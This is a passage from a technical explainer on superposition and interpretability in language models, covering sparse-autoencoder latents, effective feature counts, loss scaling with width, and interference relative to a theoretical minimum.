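One GPT-2 latent failed to distinguish between the senses of each of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label was intensifying adjectives and adverbs. A latent that detects "bank" in both senses may still match a real feature of the model, so these percentages are not error rates, but they do show that a wider dictionary does not necessarily separate meanings.

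In 2026 work described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including tests of whether a description in words predicts when a latent is active. If nearly random directions can do well on such evaluations, good scores are weak evidence that a dictionary of millions of latents has found millions of features.

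### Weighting latents by their activity

Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features without counting every latent equally. They first calculate each latent's share qᵢ of the total activation across a dataset. The effective number of features is then

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

where the sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Dividing the result by the number of neurons gives the effective number of features per neuron.

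If four latents have equal shares, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. Dead latents have a share of zero, so they don't add to the effective number, although they do count toward dictionary size.

Splitting still affects the estimate, since the effective number doubles if every latent splits into two equally active halves. The measure also gives little weight to rare features. A thousand equally active latents have an effective number of 1,000, and adding a million rare ones that together account for 1% of the activation raises it only to about 1,130. This seriously limits the measure's use for testing the capacity theory, because rare features can share dimensions with the least interference.

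Bereska and colleagues used the measure to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes and becomes more robust to such changes. This training raised the estimated effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, and lowered it when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Some researchers had suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to these changes, which might lead one to expect only a decrease.

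### Loss that falls with width

If language models are short of dimensions, making them wider should reduce their loss in a predictable way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) worked out the expected pattern using the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. The study gave the features different frequencies and used weight decay to control how many the network represented. The network dropped rare features under ordinary weight decay, but represented all of them under a modified version that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1.

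When the network stores only the D most frequent features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. The effect of extra width therefore depends on how feature frequencies are distributed in the data. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/D^(a−1).

When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference, and the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. If there are many more features than dimensions and the overlaps are evenly spread, the average squared overlap is close to 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. This is the minimum set by the Welch bound. The loss should therefore fall as 1/D, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

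Liu and colleagues tested whether loss falls as 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, using networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. When the networks stored every feature, the fitted exponents for three different frequency distributions were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. If a few features are much more frequent than the rest, the loss falls faster than 1/D, and the exponent depends on the frequencies.

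The two cases lead to very different predictions for language, where the i-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i. Suppose there are 50,000 features with these frequencies. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the loss by about 18% if the network drops the features it has no room for, and by half if it stores them all with evenly spread overlaps.

To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Each token's direction was its row in the output matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector of D numbers into a prediction of the next token. They studied four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/D, but the data were too noisy for them to fit an exponent.

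They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/D^a + L₀.

The constant L₀ is the loss that extra width cannot remove, such as loss from real uncertainty about the next word. It differs between model families and collections of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for the Chinchilla models.

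These exponents are much closer to the prediction for storing every feature than to the one for dropping rare features. But the wider models in these families also have more layers, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from how the layers process the text, and that they do not know how this part depends on depth. They suggest that this part of the loss falls at a similar rate because the models balance width and depth reasonably well.

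Other mechanisms can produce an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many units perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging their outputs reduces the error as 1/D. They consider that model relevant mainly to networks with excess capacity.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than the loss. The directions for tens of thousands of tokens cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so the architecture guarantees overlap in the output layer. Random directions in D dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/D, so this result would not show that training had found an efficient arrangement.

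The choice of features and layer also limits the conclusion. The result concerns how models store tokens, but a model may use more abstract features internally. The coordinates of the output layer's input vector are also not neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so the result does not show why individual neurons respond to unrelated things.

### How evenly features share the space

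Borobia and colleagues measured the overlaps in published dictionaries and compared the average squared interference with the theoretical minimum, which they call the floor. A dictionary is "near the floor" if its interference is only slightly above that minimum when each feature has its best linear readout. Random directions are also near the floor, and the features' shares of the space explain why.

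Let Cᵢ be the capacity of feature i under the second definition of Scherlis and colleagues, which corresponds to using the best linear readout. The capacities add up to D. When the readout is scaled to return feature i at full strength, the sum of its squared interference from all the other features is

1/Cᵢ − 1.

The total over all features is smallest when every feature has a capacity of D/N. For example, four features in a plane can each have a capacity of 0.5, which gives a total of 4. If their capacities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the total is 4.33, or 8% above the minimum.

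Random directions in a wide layer all have capacities close to D/N, because chance differences between them tend to average out. A dictionary made of several copies of the same D perpendicular directions would have capacities of exactly D/N, although no readout could distinguish features that share a direction.

Borobia and colleagues calculated the ratio of interference to the minimum for 40 published matrices. These were 24 sparse-autoencoder dictionaries from four model families and 16 weight matrices containing the output directions of neurons in the language model LFM2.5-350M. They also examined ten autoencoders trained on a copy of the language model SmolLM2-135M with random, untrained weights.

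| Directions | Interference relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders for the randomly initialized model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 matrices from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Every matrix from a trained model had more interference than random directions of the same shape. In the trained version of SmolLM2-135M, the lowest ratio to this random baseline across the ten layers was 1.0105, which was higher than the ratio in any layer of the randomly initialized copy. The autoencoders for both versions used the same training method and data, so the extra interference probably reflects what the language model learned. This comparison covers only one model, but it shows that trained dictionaries differ measurably from random ones, even if some evaluations barely distinguish them.

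Dictionary size had little effect on the ratio. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the interference was about 7% above the minimum with either 5.3 or 85.3 latents per dimension. The layer mattered more. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 in a middle layer and 1.0178 in the last layer.

A small difference in average interference can hide a larger problem for individual latents. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many latents or neuron directions could be active at once before their theory guaranteed that a linear readout and a threshold could not reliably detect at least one of them. Across the 40 matrices, the number ranged from 13 to 45. For random matrices of the same shape, it was 4 to 40 higher. These numbers describe the worst case over all possible combinations, many of which may never occur in text.

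The theory of Scherlis and colleagues predicts uneven capacities when features differ in importance. These measurements are consistent with that prediction, but testing it would require knowing how important each feature is to the model's loss. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A dead latent still has a direction, which affects the capacities of other latents, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different ratios. In the 16 weight matrices, the measured directions belong to neurons, which may each combine several features.

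### How much of the mixing is due to capacity

No one has measured how much of the mixing of unrelated features in a large model's neurons is due to limited capacity. Researchers would need to count the model's features, but even a count far above the number of neurons would not explain every mixed neuron. They would also need to show that sharing neurons between features lowers the loss, which requires knowing the features' values and their effects on the output. No method recovers all the values or all the effects from a language model.

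Some apparent mixing of unrelated features comes from shared word forms, which make neuron activations more similar for one word used in two senses than for two synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa looked in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B for the directions that depend on a word's form instead of its meaning. Removing 20 of them, at most 1% of the dimensions, reduced this gap in similarity by 37% to 51%. After they removed 50, activations were more similar for the synonyms.

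The experiment does not show how much a shortage of neurons, chance collisions and redundancy each contribute to the remaining overlap. More than one of these causes can act on the same neuron, so their contributions need not simply add up.

Comparing models of different sizes does not separate the causes either. Of the seven Pythia models in the probing study, the largest has 16,384 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the smallest. If a shortage of neurons were the cause and the features stayed the same, each compound word should need fewer neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find that compound words were about equally spread out in small and large models, while programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single neurons as models grew.

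However, larger models also learn more features. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. These new features could take up the extra neurons, leaving no more for compound words than before. Compound words could also keep sharing neurons because separating them would do little to improve the model's performance in training. The results for the Pythia models fit both explanations.
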